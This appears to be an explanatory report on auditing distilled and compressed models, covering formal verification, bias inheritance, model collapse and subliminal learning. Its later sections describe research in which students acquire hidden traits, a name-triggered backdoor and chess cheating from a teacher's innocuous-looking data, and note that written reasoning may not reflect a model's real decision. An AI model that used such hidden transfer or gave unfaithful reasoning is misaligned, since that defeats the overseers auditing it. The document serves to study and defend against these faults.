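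Another property required that "clear of conflict" never have the worst score when the intruder is far away and slow. It failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the researchers later decided that the networks' behaviour was acceptable. The networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory, so after a turn they may keep advising one for a while. A person had to notice that the written property was wrong.

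The proofs also cover less than their descriptions suggest. The property about an approaching intruder applies only when it is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away and both aircraft are flying at more than 950 feet per second. They are closing at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they cross that range in about 0.15 seconds and are less than a second from meeting. The proof doesn't cover the same encounter at 5,000 feet, where a turn would be more useful. None of the ten properties is that aircraft following the advisories will avoid each other. Proving that would also require a model of how the aircraft move, and Katz and colleagues suggest combining their method with earlier work on that question.

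### What verifiers can do now

Verifiers have improved a lot since then, and an annual competition, VNN-COMP, measures their progress. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 3,373 questions in its main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of these questions, or 94%, by proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

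ACAS Xu is now an easy test. Three tools settled all 186 questions about it, including those on which Reluplex had timed out, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. Each question had a limit of 116 seconds, and the best tools often needed less than three. Results on other networks varied more:

| Networks | Parameters | Settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Controllers with safety certificates | 1,000 to 4,000 | 12 of 12 |
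| VGGNet16, a photo classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifiers trained to be easier to verify | not given | 38 of 60 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |

The results for the controllers are the most encouraging for safety-critical systems. Engineers had combined into one network each controller, the equations of the machine it steers, and a certificate like the car's stopping-distance formula. The tools then checked whether the certificate held across the machine's whole range of states, which had two to six dimensions. It held in six of the twelve cases, and in the other six the tools found a state where it failed. An engineer can get a definite answer about how such a small controller behaves in operation, as long as the equations describe the real machine.

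A larger network is not always harder to verify. VGGNet16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, but the winning verifier had no trouble with it, partly because some of the questions about it allowed only a single pixel to change. Transformers, the type of network behind most large models, also contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. The test's designers had already shrunk and simplified the transformers to make them easier to verify, and the resulting networks classified only about 60% of ordinary images correctly.

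Engineers can train a student network to be easier to verify, but it may be noticeably less accurate. In the test of such classifiers, one network was trained to keep its answer when every pixel value changed by up to 2 levels out of 255. It got 84% of ordinary images right, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66% of its answers were correct and stable. A network of the same design, trained to withstand changes of up to 8 levels, got 57% right, and 35% of its answers could be proved correct and stable.

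### Who verifies the verifier

A verifier can itself be wrong. In 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect, or failed to supply a valid counterexample. One tool did so 955 times, largely because of a late bug, and the winner did so once. Running the network is enough to check a counterexample, but a false claim of proof is discovered only if another tool finds a counterexample.

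One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 questions about the vision transformers, far more than the winner. This may be a real advance, but the designers had removed the questions with known counterexamples, so the test could hardly catch a tool that claims to prove false properties. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other networks. Ladner and colleagues want verifiers eventually to supply proofs that a separate program can check, as code producers must do with proof-carrying code.

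Such checking will matter more as AI writes more of the tools. Researchers at Stony Brook University built the 2026 runner-up, vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It settled 3,108 questions, and the organisers recorded no incorrect answers. A large model can therefore help audit a small one without helping to train or run it.

Rounding can also undermine a proof. Many verifiers reason about exact numbers, but a computer rounds at every step, so a network that was proved to satisfy a property by a small margin may violate it in practice. Reluplex itself used rounded arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues say that its results therefore lack a full guarantee. Engineers can allow for rounding by proving a slightly stricter property. They also have to verify the version they deploy, because converting a network to lower precision for an onboard chip changes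 its parameters.

### Proofs about images

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an adopted international technical report, lists the lack of a specification written in advance as one of the problems of verifying AI. For image networks, engineers usually prove local robustness instead. They take a picture that the network classifies correctly and prove that the answer stays the same if each pixel changes slightly. Most of the image questions in the competition are about local robustness.

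Such a proof is useful against sensor noise and image tampering, but it applies only to images almost identical to the original. A pedestrian who takes one step changes thousands of pixels by far more than the proof allows. The traffic-sign networks failed even on small changes. No tool proved any property of the three networks, although two of them classified more than 95% of German test signs correctly.

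A more ambitious method uses a second network to generate the images. In one test, a generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a camera image of a car at that distance. Another network estimates the distance from the image. Engineers join the two networks, so the verifier handles five inputs instead of thousands of pixels and can check whether the estimate is right across a range of distances. That check is much closer to what a driver needs. The two best tools found proofs for 8 of the 21 questions and counterexamples for 12. But a proof covers only images that the generator can make, so it leaves out a car at night with its lights off if the generator never produces one.

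The same gap appears when a small network gets its inputs from a larger model. One set of tests concerns chatbots that give medical advice or have to admit that they are not human. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters uses them to sort the sentences into two classes. The best tools settled all 1,080 questions about the small network, but their proofs start from the 30 numbers. If the language model gives a dangerous request the same numbers as a harmless one, the small network will treat them alike. Corsi and colleagues' robot has the same weakness, because a large model interprets the scene for its small verified network.

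### Models that people read

Auditing a model by reading it gets harder as the model grows. At ten seconds a node, an auditor would need 27 hours to read VIPER's tree for the running robot once, and would still have to remember how the nodes fit together. The auditor could easily miss an odd rule there that a doctor would spot at once in the cystic fibrosis checklist.

Rudin's objection to explaining a black box with a simple model holds even when the two almost always agree. Suppose they agree on 99.9% of a million driving decisions, and 1,000 of those decisions are rare, dangerous cases. The 1,000 disagreements could be those same cases, leaving an auditor with a good description of routine driving and a false one of every dangerous case. For the same reason, a proof about a student model may not hold for its teacher, so it is useful only if the student is the model that runs.

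### Inspecting the large model instead

If people could inspect large models well enough, they would have less reason to replace them with small ones. Many large models now write out their reasoning before they answer. A driving model might write that a cyclist is looking over one shoulder and may be about to turn, and then slow down. An investigator could read that reasoning after an accident. A small network that converts camera images into steering commands leaves no comparable record, so in this respect the large model may be easier to inspect.

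A model's written reasoning is another of its outputs, and may not be what produced the decision. A driving model can slow down because of a shadow and write that it slowed for a cyclist. Engineers can test for this by changing the text and seeing whether the decision changes, but each test covers only one decision. Training can also make the explanations more convincing without making the decisions any better. A car that has to brake within a fraction of a second may not have time to write anything.

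In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most individual neurons are understandable, contrary to the usual view that each one mixes unrelated concepts. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have a single main function, counting positive and negative activity separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published the next month, supports part of this, finding that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time.

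If this holds up, auditors will find it easier to look for a particular fault, such as a driving model that relies on a car's brake lights and ignores its movement. That is still far from a guarantee. In a model with a million neurons, an unexplained 10% would be 100,000 neurons. Auditors could also know what each neuron does without knowing what the neurons do together, and ARC's researchers failed to explain a network with only 432 parameters to their own standard. These methods also don't favour large models in particular, since people can use them on a small network too.

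### How much the audit has to achieve

An example with invented numbers shows how good an audit has to be. Suppose a system makes a million decisions, 1,000 of them in rare cases. The large model fails in 0.001% of routine decisions and 5% of rare ones, while the small model fails in 0.002% of routine decisions and 15% of rare ones.

| | Routine failures | Rare failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
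| Large model | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Small model | 20 | 150 | 170 |

Both models are right more than 99.98% of the time, but the small one fails almost three times as often. To break even, engineers have to remove 110 of its 170 failures:

$$1-\frac{60}{170}\approx 65\%$$

Only checks that the large model can't also have count towards the 65%. Both models could have a runtime checker, simulator tests and people who review their decisions. If a runtime checker stops half of each model's failures, the large model has 30 left and the small one has 85, so the audit still has to remove 65% of the small model's remaining failures. Proofs about the whole model, near-exhaustive tests and rules that people can read are usually possible only for the small model. The large model may also have a check of its own. If people or software reading its reasoning could catch 30% of its original 60 failures, 42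 would remain, and the small model would need an audit that removed 75% of its failures.

The result depends mostly on the rare cases. Even a perfect audit of the routine decisions would leave the small model with 150 failures. If the small model failed in only 10% of rare cases, it would have 120 failures, and the audit would have to remove half of them. If it failed in 5%, as the large model does, it would have 70 failures, and the audit would have to remove only 14% of them.

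An audit can cover rare cases if engineers can specify them as ranges of input values. For example, five numbers can describe an aircraft approaching at an unusual angle and speed, so a verifier can check that encounter just as it would a common one. A proof that covers such encounters is far more valuable than their share of the model's decisions suggests. But nobody can specify a person in a wheelchair chasing a duck across the road as a range of pixel values, so an audit of a small model that works from camera images is likely to miss the cases in which the model does worst.

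Failures also differ in how much harm they do. Suppose a fifth of each model's failures are dangerous, 12 for the large model and 34 for the small one. If proofs rule out 24 of the small model's dangerous failures, it has 10 left and is safer than the large model, although it still fails 146 times in all. Engineers who can prove only a few properties should therefore choose the ones that prevent deaths.

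In practice nobody knows these failure rates in advance, and ordinary tests are bad at revealing them. A random sample of 10,000 decisions would contain, on average, 0.6 failures by the large model and 1.7 by the small one, which is too few to tell the models apart. A sample of 400 rare cases would contain, on average, 20 and 60 failures, a difference that is easy to detect. But finding 400 rare cases by random sampling would take about 400,000 decisions, and someone would have to recognise each rare case among them.

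## Errors and biases that pass from teacher to student

A student model that learns from a teacher's answers also learns from the wrong ones. Anyone who checks the answers can find these faults, except in subliminal learning, where the student picks up a trait from data with no visible connection to it. How much harm the errors do depends largely on whether they are random or systematic.

Suppose a hospital has a large model, the teacher, label scans from 10,000 patients who have a disease, 9,000 from group A and 1,000 from group B. The teacher finds every case in group A but misses 20% of those in group B, so it finds 98% of cases overall.

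If the teacher's misses are random, similar scans get the right label four times out of five. A student that follows the majority label of five similar scans has a 6% chance of learning the wrong answer, and with 25 scans the chance falls to 0.04%. With enough data, the student finds nearly all the cases in group B and does better than its teacher. The random errors still affect its confidence, because it learns to give these scans an 80% probability of disease when the true figure is 100%. If doctors act only on probabilities above 90%, they will miss all of these cases.

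Now suppose the teacher misses every scan in which the disease appears as a faint shadow. It labels all 200 of those scans "healthy", so the student learns that faint shadows are healthy, and more labels from the same teacher only make the student more certain. The student scores 100% when tested on the teacher's labels and still finds 98% of cases when tested on correct labels, so nobody will notice the problem unless they look at group B separately.

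### Losses that the average hides

Shrinking a model can add errors that the large one didn't make. Early evidence came from pruning, which removes parameters from a network and involves no teacher. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 copies of a photo classifier at each level of pruning. They counted how many of the 1,000 classes had a change in accuracy significantly larger or smaller than the overall change.

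| Parameters removed | Overall accuracy | Classes affected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | – |
| 30% | 76.5% | 68 |
| 50% | 75.9% | 170 |
| 70% | 75.0% | 372 |
| 90% | 72.6% | 637 |

The statistical test would flag about 50 of the 1,000 classes by chance, so the result at 30% pruning is weak evidence of an effect, but the counts at higher pruning levels are far too large to be chance. Some classes improved with pruning, though the average loss was much larger than the average gain. Storing the parameters as 8-bit integers did less harm, affecting 119 to 144 classes.

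Compression can raise error rates more for some groups of people than for others. Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, pruned a network that classifies whether a celebrity in a photo has blond hair. Blond women made up 14% of the training photos and blond men 0.85%. Removing 95% of the parameters lowered overall accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%, but the error rate rose by about half for older men, from 2.5% to 3.7%, and by 8% for young men. These low error rates are misleading because a network can classify most men correctly by hardly ever labelling a man blond. Before pruning, the network already missed 63% of the blond men.

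Distillation can have a similar effect even when the student is as large as the teacher. In *Teacher's pet* (2021), Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues compared distilled photo classifiers with identical networks trained on the true labels. In one test, distillation raised average accuracy by 0.4 percentage points but lowered it by 2.6 points in the ten worst classes. With a smaller student, accuracy in the ten worst classes fell by 3.6 points. In a test that used census data to predict who had a high income, distillation raised overall accuracy by 3.1 points but lowered it by 5.9 points for Asian men and 2.4 points for Black women.

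Lukasik and colleagues traced the drops in accuracy to classes where the teacher was confidently wrong. On an easier dataset with 100 equally common classes, distillation improved accuracy on the worst class as well as on average. When they made most of those classes rare, distillation again reduced accuracy on the worst class.

A student can also benefit from how its teacher treats different groups. In *What's Left After Distillation?*, Mohammadshahi and Ioannou (2024) found that raising the distillation temperature, which spreads the teacher's probabilities more evenly, made the student's strengths and weaknesses more like the teacher's. At a temperature of 2, the student's accuracy differed significantly from the teacher's in 314 of 1,000 photo classes. At 10, it differed from the teacher's in only 86 classes, but now differed in 408 from that of the same small network trained without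 a teacher.

Distillation can make a small model fairer if the teacher is fairer than the small model would be by itself. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou tested how often models caught toxic posts, and how often they wrongly flagged harmless ones, depending on the gender of the people targeted. The larger of the two gender gaps was 1.6 points for the teacher and 4.8 for a small model trained without a teacher. For distilled students, it fell from 4.4 at a temperature of 1 to 1.3 at a temperature of 9. On their image datasets, the benefit disappeared at temperatures of 20 and above, where the teacher's probabilities are almost equal and contain little information.

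### Whether a teacher's fairness survives

Developers often train large models to avoid biases and shortcuts, such as recognising waterbirds by the water behind them. In *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025) tested whether students keep the benefit. They measured how much accuracy a model loses when the shortcut stops working. The students' loss differed from their teachers' by an average of 12.7 points, and was often larger. A bigger teacher didn't reliably help. Small models debiased the same way without a teacher did about as well on the difficult examples as distilled ones, so a developer who mainly wants to remove a shortcut may not need a teacher.

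Studies of language models in 2026 also found that good behaviour may not carry over. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared models distilled from a strong reasoning model with ordinary chat models of the same size. On ordinary prompts, the distilled models gave stereotyped answers 10.5% of the time, compared with 4.9% for the chat models. The difference in toxicity was much smaller, at 20.3% compared with 17.7%. The pattern depends on the training method. Models trained directly on written-out reasoning gave stereotyped answers about as often as the chat models, but their toxicity was 41.9%.

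Aggarwal, Gorti and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, found a larger change on a much narrower test. In 50 dilemmas, models had to choose whether people labelled "criminal" or other people would die. Two chat models with 7 and 8 billion parameters chose the criminals with probabilities of 16% and 1%. For distilled models of the same sizes and families, the probabilities were 96% and 59%, closer to the 87% and 100% of two smaller models. The training clearly changed the models' choices, though people may disagree about whether choosing the criminals shows prejudice.

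Neither study tested the teacher, so neither can show whether the students copied its bias or failed to learn its restraint. *DART* (2026) reports a student that learned to reason about when people should be treated differently but did not learn the teacher's unstated limits on what it would write. After further training to repair this, the student was more accurate and less toxic than the original model.

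Bias can also enter through training examples that a language model writes. In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues had a language model with 8 billion parameters write biographies, most of them deliberately biased. They then trained the same model on real biographies mixed with the generated ones, which made up 5% to 50% of the data. The model became better at identifying men's professions and worse at identifying women's. It also recommended higher salaries for both, with a larger increase for men.

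In a separate experiment on cultural bias, making 10% or 20% of the data biased generally improved performance on tasks less related to the bias, such as detecting hate speech. A developer looking only at those results would have kept the biased data. The direction of a bias is also hard to predict. When Li and colleagues repeated the gender experiment with GPT-4o-mini, recommended salaries rose for women and fell for men.

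### Confidence in the wrong answers

A hospital might have doctors review every scan on which the student is less than 90% confident. This works only if the student is well calibrated. Lukasik and colleagues found that students largely copied their teacher's misplaced confidence, and Cheng and colleagues found that distilled models tended to be more confident than models trained without a teacher.

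A student can even be perfectly calibrated on average and badly calibrated for one group. Suppose it gives 10,000 answers with 95% confidence, 9,000 about group A and 1,000 about group B. It is right 97% of the time for A and 77% for B:

$$0.9\times 97\%+0.1\times 77\%=95\%$$

The usual calibration test would not detect the problem, and the doctors would review none of the 230 errors about group B. Correcting the student's confidence with a single number worked for the network-traffic classifiers, but it can't help here because the confidence is already right on average. The hospital needs enough correct labels from group B to measure and adjust the student's confidence for that group.

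### Repeated training on model output

Errors can build up when each model learns from the output of the one before. Li and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Shumailov and colleagues, which found that repeated training on generated data can permanently ruin a model's performance, an effect called model collapse. A driving company could create a loop of this kind of training if it trained each new simulator on scenes generated by the last, though a single teacher and student don't form one.

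Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, describe the training data in round $t$ as a mixture:

$$D_t=(1-\lambda_t)D_0+\lambda_t p_t$$

Suppose one real road scene in 100 contains an overturned lorry, and each simulator generates 100 scenes to train the next. Even if the first simulator reproduces this proportion exactly, there is a 37% chance ($0.99^{100}$) that none of its scenes contains an overturned lorry. If that happens and no real data are added, neither the next simulator nor any later one will be trained on such a scene. Other rare scenes disappear in the same way, and in the theoretical limit the simulator produces only one kind of scene.

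If half of every training set is real, overturned lorries make up at least 0.5% of the scenes on average, so they can return after a round in which the model generates few or none. Xie and Hu report that adding generated data to the real data, instead of replacing it, limits collapse. The safe share of generated data depends on the task, and they also cite evidence that even a small share can cause collapse. Always picking a model's most likely outputs makes collapse worse because it removes rare cases from the next training set. Developers can watch for early signs, such as less varied output and worse performance on rare cases.

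Keeping real data may not stop a bias from growing. Li and colleagues mixed equal parts of real and generated biographies in each of several rounds. The gap between the salaries recommended for men and women widened, and accuracy eventually fell for both.

### Matching the remedy to the fault

Where the teacher is systematically wrong, engineers need true labels. Lukasik and colleagues reduce the teacher's influence on the classes it gets wrong. In the distillation loss, they replace the single weight $\alpha$ on the teacher's answers with a separate one for each class $y$:

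$$\alpha_y=\max\big(0,\;\bar p_y-\bar p_{\text{other}}\big)$$

Here $\bar p_y$ is the average probability that the teacher gives to the right class, and $\bar p_{\text{other}}$ is the average it gives to each wrong class, both measured on labelled examples kept out of its training. With three classes, a teacher that averages 0.9 for the right class and 0.05 for each of the others gets a weight of 0.85. If it averages 0.2 for the right class and 0.4 for each of the others, the weight is zero and the student learns that class only from the true labels.

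On the dataset with 100 mostly rare classes, accuracy on the ten worst classes was 2.3% without a teacher, 0.9% with ordinary distillation and 4.2% with this method. On a larger dataset of rare classes, the method did no better than ordinary distillation on the 100 worst classes. The method also needs true labels for the training data, so a hospital whose only labels come from the teacher can't use it.

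Using several teachers helps if they make different mistakes. If three teachers each miss 20% of group B independently, a majority of them misses only about 10%, but voting doesn't help if they all miss the faint shadows. *Knowledge distillation across teacher architectures for compact diabetic retinopathy grading* (2026) compared three teachers of different designs that grade eye disease from photographs. All were right about 82% to 83% of the time. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, they scored at least 0.98 for healthy eyes but only 0.31 to 0.42 for severe disease. Using different designs didn't prevent this shared weakness. Teachers trained on different hospitals' data might be more independent.

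Giving a small group's examples more weight can help when the labels are right but the student neglects the group. When the labels are wrong, it reinforces the errors. Training on equal numbers of examples from each group may not produce equal accuracy either. *FERD* (2025) found that students trained on equal numbers of generated images from each class still had their teacher's strengths and weaknesses, and argued for unequal numbers. *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment* (2026), which studied condensing datasets rather than models, found that differences in group size alone didn't explain unfairness.

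Engineers can look for errors that shrinking has added by comparing the large and small models' answers. Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues did this with their hair-colour networks. After they removed 90% of the parameters, the most common answer among 30 pruned networks differed from the most common answer among 30 full ones on about a sixth of the test photos. Even the full networks were right on only about half of these photos, and uncommon groups were overrepresented in them. This check needs no labels, so engineers can use it to choose which cases a person should examine. But it can't find errors that the student copied from the teacher, such as the 200 missed patients in the hospital example, because the two models agree on all of them.

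To find those patients, the hospital needs separate results for each group, based on correct labels. It needs roughly 250 patients from group B who have the disease to measure a detection rate of about 80% to within 5 points. An ordinary random sample would contain too few, so the hospital should seek them out.

Small samples can also create false alarms about fairness. *Distilling Foundation Models for Agentic What-If Reasoning* (2026) reports that distillation reduced one measure of unfairness from 0.093 to 0.080 between the sexes but raised it from 0.431 to 0.490 between racial groups. The paper included any racial group with at least 20 people in the test data, and in a group of 20, one changed prediction can shift the measure by 0.05 or more.

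All these checks take time and labelled data, but they would still be needed if the large model were deployed directly, because a biased teacher is also biased in deployment. The large hair-colour network missed 63% of blond men and the heavily pruned one missed about 68%, so most of these errors were present before pruning. Deploying the large model avoids only the errors that distillation or shrinking adds.

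The student has an advantage if its faults are easier to find and fix. If the teacher is used only during development, engineers have a chance to correct its labels before they affect a patient. If doctors relabelled the 1,000 scans from group B, they could correct all 200 errors, and the hospital could retrain the student. If the student is a readable checklist, an auditor could also see at once that it ignores faint shadows. But if the student is an opaque network that reads the scans directly, finding the fault takes the same labelled patients as it would with the large model.

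## Hidden traits and tampered training data

In subliminal learning, a teacher model passes a hidden trait to its student through answers that can all be correct, so correcting the teacher's errors doesn't prevent the transfer. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) first reported this effect in language models.

Researchers told a language model that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They filtered out every reply that contained anything except numbers, then trained a fresh copy of the original model, which had never received the owl instruction, on the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, this student chose owls far more often than the original model did.

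The published version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) gives figures for GPT-4.1. The student mentioned its teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite, so training on numbers doesn't produce the preference by itself.

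Harmful traits pass in the same way. A student trained by a teacher that gave harmful answers also gave them, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the training data. Traits also passed through computer code and step-by-step solutions to maths problems, which are closer to what developers train on. Cloud and colleagues could not reliably find the trait in the examples, either by reading many of them or by asking language models to look for it.

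### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved that a small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, provided that both started from the same parameters. Call those parameters $\theta_0$, and suppose the teacher got its trait from one small step that reduced a loss $L_{\text{trait}}$:

$$\theta_T=\theta_0-\varepsilon\,\nabla L_{\text{trait}}(\theta_0)$$

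The student starts at $\theta_0$ and learns to match the teacher's output on some input, such as a list of numbers. Let $J$ be the matrix that gives the change in each output for a small change in each parameter. The teacher's output differs from the student's by about $J(\theta_T-\theta_0)$. A training step of size $\eta$ that reduces the squared difference changes the student's parameters by

$$\delta=\eta\,J^{\top}J(\theta_T-\theta_0)$$

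and this changes the student's trait loss by about

$$\nabla L_{\text{trait}}(\theta_0)\cdot\delta=-\frac{\eta}{\varepsilon}\,\big\|J(\theta_T-\theta_0)\big\|^2$$

The right-hand side is the negative of a square, so for any input the trait loss falls or stays the same.

Suppose a toy model has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, which both start at zero. Its preference for owls is $a$, and its output on numbers is $a+b$. The teacher learns to prefer owls by raising $a$ to 1, which also raises its number output to 1. A student with the same start matches that output by raising $a$ and $b$ equally, to 0.5 each, so it acquires half of the teacher's preference for owls. In a model that developed from different random values, the output on numbers might be $b-a$. A student of this kind matches the teacher's output by moving $b$ to 0.5 and $a$ to −0.5, which makes it dislike owls.

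The proof covers only one small training step, while real training takes thousands. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tests longer training by repeating an experiment in which Cloud and colleagues had found the effect outside language models. The experiment uses a network of about 270,000 parameters that reads handwritten digits, with ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs that mean nothing. The teacher learned from pictures of digits, and its extra outputs shifted only because the rest of the network changed. The student started from the same random parameters as the teacher and learned to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of noise.

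The student's training data contained no digits, yet it classified 55% of the test digits correctly, averaged over 100 repetitions. Guessing would give 10%. Kitkana and Arora then removed the part of each training step that also improved digit classification. The student still matched the extra outputs as well as before, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10%. The removed part was tiny, because the student's steps were almost at right angles to the direction that improves digit classification, but its effect had accumulated over the whole of training.

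*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) extends the mathematics to many steps and finds that the helpful part persists, although the strict guarantee doesn't. Its theory also predicts, and its experiments confirm, that the student learns more about digits when it has more extra outputs to match.

### Teachers and students that start differently

Engineers usually distil a large model into a smaller one, which can't have the same parameters. The proof doesn't cover this case, and researchers disagree about what happens in it.

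Cloud and colleagues found no transfer from GPT-4.1 nano to a Qwen2.5 student. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, tested transfer for three animals, in both directions, between a Qwen model and an OLMo model, each with about 7 billion parameters. Four of the six students named the animal less often than before, and the largest gain was 1.3 percentage points. When teacher and student were the same Qwen model, the gain for cats was 66 points. Qwen students of other sizes gained at most 0.7 points.

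Tang and colleagues did thousands of runs with smaller models, mostly from the Pythia family, and reached a different conclusion. They measured how much probability each student gave to its teacher's favourite animal, and counted the students that scored above every control student. In all the conditions below, far more students did so than would be expected by chance.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
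|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo models with different starting parameters and training text | 37% | 2.5 |

The medians leave out the runs that failed to beat every control, so the typical gain was even smaller. The two studies are compatible, because Blank and colleagues tested only a handful of students and could easily have missed a gain of one to three points that appears in one run out of five. A different starting point makes the effect much weaker but doesn't rule it out, and rare runs can be far from the median. One student with a different starting point and data order gained 61 points. Many of the strongest results between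 different Pythia models came after long training that had also damaged the student's general language ability.

Using a teacher and student with different starting points gave much less protection in on-policy distillation, where the teacher scores the student's own text. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. Among Pythia models of the same size, students that shared their teacher's starting point had no consistent advantage. Part of the signal was visible, because the teacher gave extra probability to animal names even where the text didn't mention animals. Removing those names from the loss sharply reduced the transfer, and almost none remained from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one. Engineers who use soft labels should therefore inspect the probabilities as well as the text.

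### What carries the trait

Blank and colleagues explain the effect with steering vectors. Each layer of a language model represents text as a long list of numbers, and a steering vector is a fixed list added to it to change the model's behaviour. An instruction to love cats has nearly the same effect as adding one such vector, and a student trained on numbers the teacher generated learns a similar vector. When the researchers removed the learned vector from the student, more than half of the cat-loving behaviour disappeared. For some animals, including giraffes and frogs, steering vectors couldn't make the original model prefer them, and students didn't pick up preferences for those animals either.

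This can't be the whole explanation, because Blank and colleagues found that it doesn't account for the digit network. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) also passed on abilities that a single vector reproduces only partly. Their teacher learned to predict the outputs of a small random network, an arbitrary rule no model could have seen before. They then trained a student on the teacher's word lists and everyday answers, with every digit removed. The student's predictions explained 38% of the variation in the rule's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for the best linear formula. This worked only when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities. When trained on the teacher's words alone, it learned the format of the answers but nothing about the rule.

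Two of their other results are more worrying for safety. One teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained only on its number lists also answered in French for 23.5% of those prompts, and never for prompts with a man's name or no name. This is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, so testers who don't use the trigger won't see it. Another teacher cheated at computer chess. Its students tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model.

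The signal may depend on accidental connections inside the model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that adding random noise to the parameters shared by teacher and student made the transfer stronger. In some models the signal is very simple. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that kept only the frequencies of its first numbers, Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference, but OLMo students acquired only 5% to 36%.

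How developers train the student also strongly affects whether it acquires the teacher's trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to low-rank adapters, which train a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) shows that adapters aren't necessary. With 25,800 number lists from a teacher that preferred cats, a student with the smallest adapter named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully retrained student. With 500,000 lists, the fully retrained student also acquired the preference strongly. The same data can therefore be harmless in one training run and harmful in another, so an auditor can't establish that the data are safe by examining them alone.

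### Looking for an unknown trait

Data attribution could help filter out hidden traits because it doesn't rely on what an example says, but it has worked inconsistently in tests. It estimates how much each training example contributed to a behaviour from the changes the example makes to the model's parameters. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, tried three versions on three models. In one Qwen model with a preference for dogs, the top-scoring tenth of the tokens produced the whole effect on its own, so the tokens responsible had scored highly. The same version did worse for elephants, and scoring whole lists instead of tokens mostly failed on an OLMo model. The researchers couldn't explain why attribution worked only in some cases.

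Attribution also requires the engineers to know the trait, because they have to supply examples of the behaviour. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that students also come to prefer things similar to the teacher's favourite, sometimes more strongly than the favourite itself, so even a test based on a good guess can miss the change.

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, propose a method for traits that nobody has named. The teacher writes several datasets for different tasks. Engineers train a separate copy of the original model on each and record how its parameters change. A trait should change them in much the same way every time, while the skills needed vary from task to task. If $\bar\Delta$ is the average change and $S$ measures how the changes vary between datasets, the estimated direction of the trait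 is

$$\hat u\;\propto\;S^{-1}\bar\Delta$$

Suppose four datasets change the parameters by 1.1, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.9 in the direction of the trait, and by 2, 8, 2 and 8 in the direction of a skill. The average is 1 for the trait and 5 for the skill, so the average change points mostly towards the skill. The variance is 0.01 for the trait and 9 for the skill. Dividing each average by its variance gives 100 for the trait and about 0.6 for the skill, so the estimated direction points almost entirely towards the trait. Engineers can then exaggerate this direction in the model and see what changes. In tests with animal preferences, models with the direction exaggerated mentioned the animal in answers about other subjects, and removing the direction suppressed the preference with almost no loss of skill.

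The method always returns some direction, so a person has to judge whether that direction represents a trait. The method also assumes that the trait isn't needed for the tasks. That is reasonable for a preference for owls, but a habit of driving too close to the car in front would be hard to separate from the skill of driving.

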